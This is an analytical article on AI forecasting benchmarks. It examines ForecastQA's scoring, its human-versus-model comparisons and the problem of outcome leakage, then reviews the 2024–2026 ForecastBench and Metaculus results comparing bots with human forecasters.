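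Paleka and colleagues argue that accuracy should never be the main measure for yes-no forecasts, because it gives forecasters no reason to state honest probabilities. ForecastQA illustrates the problem, since the choice of measure determines which model ranks first. For anyone acting on the probabilities, the closed-book model was the better forecaster. Some of its lead might be easy to remove, however, because making all of a competing model's probabilities less extreme can improve that model's Brier score without changing which answers it picks.

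### What happens when the model sees the answer

Jin and colleagues also tested BERT-base, a smaller version of BERT, without the time constraint. It answered 54.7% of the questions correctly under the constraint, 76.9% when given the gold article, and 84.4% when given only the sentence from that article that contains the answer.

This is good evidence that most of the questions have an answer that the model can identify when given the relevant text. BERT-base reads well enough to gain 22 points from the right article, so a general inability to read news text can't explain the low forecasting scores. The model probably gains a further 7.5 points from the single sentence because that sentence is hard to find in a long article. BERT can read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the sentence may also have been cut off in some cases. Even when given the sentence, the model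 gets about one question in six wrong. Some of these mistakes are probably due to misreading and others to bad questions, but the score doesn't show how many of each.

The test doesn't show that better retrieval would bring a forecaster anywhere near 76.9%. The gold article reports the outcome, which articles published before the event can't do. Even the best possible forecaster would get some questions wrong, because some events are hard to predict from anything published beforehand. The test also doesn't show that the questions are good forecasting questions, since the one about Gauff's age would pass it easily.

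### Where the models went wrong

Jin and colleagues examined 50 of the errors by hand to find their causes. They attributed 32% to a lack of common sense and 28% to the search finding the wrong articles. In another 24%, the model had relevant evidence but used it wrongly, and 8% involved numbers.

In a sample of 50, these are 16, 14, 12 and 4 cases, so the order of the first three could easily change with a different sample. But the split suggests that a better search engine would not be enough. If the sample is typical of the best model's errors, fixing every search error would raise its accuracy from 60.1% to about 71%, assuming the model then used the right articles correctly.

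The examples in the error analysis include the Olympics question and one about Roger Federer's age. A model that gets these wrong has failed at recall or arithmetic, which is little evidence of how well it can forecast. The four categories also omit an important kind of error, the sensible forecast that turns out wrong. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a good forecaster will predict it and be wrong 30% of the time. Some of the errors that Jin and colleagues attributed to poor common sense or misused evidence may have been sensible forecasts, but it's very hard to tell the difference once the outcome is known.

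## People against models

An accuracy of 60% is hard to judge without knowing how well people do on the same questions. Jin and colleagues gave 150 questions, drawn at random from the test set, to seven computer science graduate students who had not helped write them. In one condition, the students read the ten articles retrieved for each question. In the other, they could use Google Search, limited to articles from before the question's date. The majority vote on each question counted as the human answer.

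| Accuracy | All questions | Yes-no | Four-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, ten articles | 60.1% | 70.3% | 48.4% |
| People, ten articles | 71.2% | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| People, Google Search | 79.4% | 81.3% | 77.4% |

### The 19-point gap

The ForecastQA abstract reports that the best model trailed people by about 19 points, but those people could search the web, while the model had only ten articles. When people had the same ten articles, they led by 11.1 points. Even then, they probably had more text to use, because they could read each article to the end, while BERT was limited to 512 tokens. The gold articles, which come from the same collection, average about 720 tokens.

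The lead also depended on the type of question. With the same articles, people were 16.5 points ahead on four-choice questions but only 4.3 points ahead on yes-no questions.

With only 150 questions, some of this could be luck. The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which gives 3.7 points for the people's 71.2% and 1.5 for the model's 60.1%. The standard error of the difference is √(3.7² + 1.5²), or about 4 points, so the 95% margin is about 8 points either way. The 11.1-point gap exceeds that, and so does the 19.3-point gap. On four-choice questions the margin is 12 to 14 points, so the 16.5-point lead probably isn't luck either. On yes-no questions it is about 10 points, and a lead of 4.3 could easily be chance. Comparing both sides on the same 150 questions would have been more precise, but Jin and colleagues give the model's score only for the full test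 set.

The 71.2% also doesn't match the test set's mix of questions. The scores on the two question types average to 71.2% only if about 65% of the questions are yes-no, compared with 53% in the test set. With the test set's mix, people would score about 70.1%, and their lead would shrink to 10 points. The Google score doesn't have this problem. Perhaps the students skipped more of the four-choice questions in the first condition, but this is a guess.

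The majority vote gave people a further advantage. If seven people each have a 65% chance of getting a yes-no question right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 80% of the time. Seven students from one field probably make many of the same mistakes, so voting would have helped them less. Without their individual scores, we can't tell how a typical student compared with the model.

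The students had no training as forecasters, so 79.4% is not an upper limit on what people can do. They picked the right answer more often than the models, but they didn't give probabilities, so there is no human Brier score and no way to tell whether their confidence matched their accuracy.

Jin and colleagues also asked whether more training data would close the gap between models and people. They extrapolated the learning curve of the closed-book BERT-base, which is given no articles, and expected the model to reach about 70% with 100,000 training questions, roughly 12 times as many as they had. That would nearly match people who had read ten articles. Such a long extrapolation is speculative, and some of the gain might come from learning the question writers' habits.

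### When the forecaster already knows

The students answered the questions after the events had happened. Jin and colleagues asked them to ignore what they knew of the outcomes, and to skip any question where they couldn't. On average they skipped 28.3% of the questions. If all seven students saw every question, a typical question got about five votes.

Skipping questions whose outcomes people clearly remember doesn't stop vague memories from influencing their other answers. One ForecastQA question asks who will drop Japan as a trading partner in August 2019, and the choices are South Korea, South Africa, Syria and Portugal. A student who picks South Korea may be reasoning from a long history of quarrels between neighbours or half-remembering the headlines, and may not know which. The human scores are therefore probably somewhat too high, though it's hard to say by how much.

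Jin and colleagues were stricter with the models. They left RoBERTa and ALBERT, two newer language models, out of the main results because both had trained on text from after 1 January 2019, the earliest date in the dataset. In a separate test, RoBERTa-large scored 61.3%, compared with 59.1% for BERT-large in the same set-up. RoBERTa came out in July 2019 and the questions run until November, so its training text can't have included many of the outcomes, and its score doesn't show that leakage is harmless. It may also just be a better model. ALBERT-large scored only 50.6% and was not far above chance on four-choice questions, so something other than leakage clearly affected these scores.

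Today's language models have trained on text from long after 2019, possibly including the gold articles, so a high score on ForecastQA could come mostly from memory. Later papers cite the dataset, but none appears to report a new score on it.

Telling a model to pretend that it is still 2019 doesn't solve the problem, because language models can't reliably judge which parts of their knowledge date from before the cutoff, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (February 2026). A carefully built test environment can't remove what a model learned in training either, so *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) requires the forecast date to fall after the training cutoff of every model tested.

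Another option is to estimate the leakage and correct for it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) relates a model's error to how long before or after its training cutoff each question resolved, and accounts for question difficulty with information such as crowd forecasts made at the time. Part of any difference in error between old and new questions does not come from leakage, because a model knows less about the background to events long after its cutoff. ForecastQA has no crowd forecasts from 2019, so this correction would be hard to apply.

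A more promising approach would be to use a language model trained only on text written before 2019. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of leakage in economic forecasting, notes that researchers have now built models with strict date limits of this kind. Such a model could be tested fairly on ForecastQA, provided it searched the original collection of articles and not the live web.

### Why a date filter is not enough

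Searching the live web also leaks later information, even when the search is limited by date. As the "jan 6" search showed, later events can influence which old articles come up. Paleka and colleagues also found an article dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announcement of October 2024.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return later information. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and ran Google searches limited to before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

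The leaks happened in several ways. Some sites had updated an old page, such as a missile database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Others showed a new headline beside an old article, or gave the wrong date for their last update. A page could also leak an answer by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war reveals that there was none by 2024.

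To see how much this matters, El Lahib and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, forecast 93 yes-no questions from after its training cutoff. They used the version of the Brier score in which a 50% forecast gets 0.25 and lower scores are better. The model scored 0.242 with pages free of later information, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with leaky pages. They had picked questions for which the search had found the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller. The same model also judged which pages leaked, though its judgments matched those of human checkers fairly well.

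ForecastQA's models searched a fixed collection of articles, so these problems hardly affect them, but the students who used Google may have benefited. They scored 8.2 points above the condition with ten articles, and some of that difference could be leakage. Pages had less time to change before the students searched than in most of the 2026 audit, but even for the audit's most recent questions, from 2025, about 27% of the pages Google returned contained later information. The 11-point gap is therefore the better estimate of how far the models of 2021 were behind people, and the 19-point gap probably overstates it.

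### Questions that are still open

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by asking about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this with market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and dataset questions, which a program generates by filling in templates using series such as share prices and conflict statistics.

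In 2024 people were still clearly ahead of language models on it. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists Brier scores of 0.096 for superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 0.121 for the general public. The best language model scored 0.136 on its own and 0.122 when given a crowd's forecast. An even guess would score 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. Cassi's system, which combines several language models with a news search, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind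 systems were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is weaker support for parity. Among the language-model systems the institute had named, Cassi's was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

The main weakness of this comparison is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so they and the newer systems answered different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, which for a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due, as *The copier line* explains. A system that copies the price therefore gets an adjusted error of zero, and one that improves on it gets a negative error. The superforecasters' score comes from 521 dataset questions and only 57 market questions, yet each type of question counts for half of the total. A few surprising outcomes among those 57 could change their score noticeably.

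Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this dispute, but its objections are reasonable. In *Not So Fast*, the company complains that steadily improving systems are competing against a human score fixed in 2024. Superforecasters quoted in its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* add that with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. They also note that many questions reward access to data more than judgment. The institute acknowledges the problem with the 2024 score and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

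The comparison gives people an advantage because, as a reader commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, it sets a single model against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. ForecastQA's use of a majority vote has the same problem. Cassi's system pools several models, so it is a fairer match for a crowd.

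### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus runs a more direct test. It puts the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", and to automated forecasters known as bots, which can't see the Pros' answers. The ten best bots, chosen on other questions, form the opposing team. On a yes-no question, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

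where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If an event happens after the bots gave it 70% and the Pros 80%, the bots score −13.4. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score for each season with a Pro comparison. The 95% intervals for the first four seasons come from *AI forecasting in 2026*.

| Season | Bots' score against Pros | 95% interval |
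|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

Until mid-2025 the bots showed no clear sign of catching up, but by spring 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The interval also shrank from about 17 points to 7, although the number of questions hardly changed (93 and 99), so the difference between the two teams must have varied much less from question to question. The summer result, published on 1 December 2026, is too close to tell which side was better.

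In spring, nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, and in summer four did. Bots scored much better in teams, but only when the teams were made up of good bots. In Metaculus' spring analysis, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

In the spring, the bots lost by 2.51 points on yes-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones, but won by 3.47 on questions with a numerical answer. ForecastQA's models were also furthest behind on multiple choice, and SAGE's did best where there was a series of numbers. But only nine of the spring questions were multiple-choice, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

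Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup. In August, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer cup, which was still running. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company whose bot came third in the spring cup, but describes these results as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

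In November 2026, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. The Metaculus and ForecastBench results are better evidence that AI forecasters equal the best people than that they beat them. Alexander then asks whether this skill carries over to other kinds of question, such as how a Democratic win at the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Such forecasts are harder to check, because if the Democrats lose, nobody finds out what would have happened had they won.
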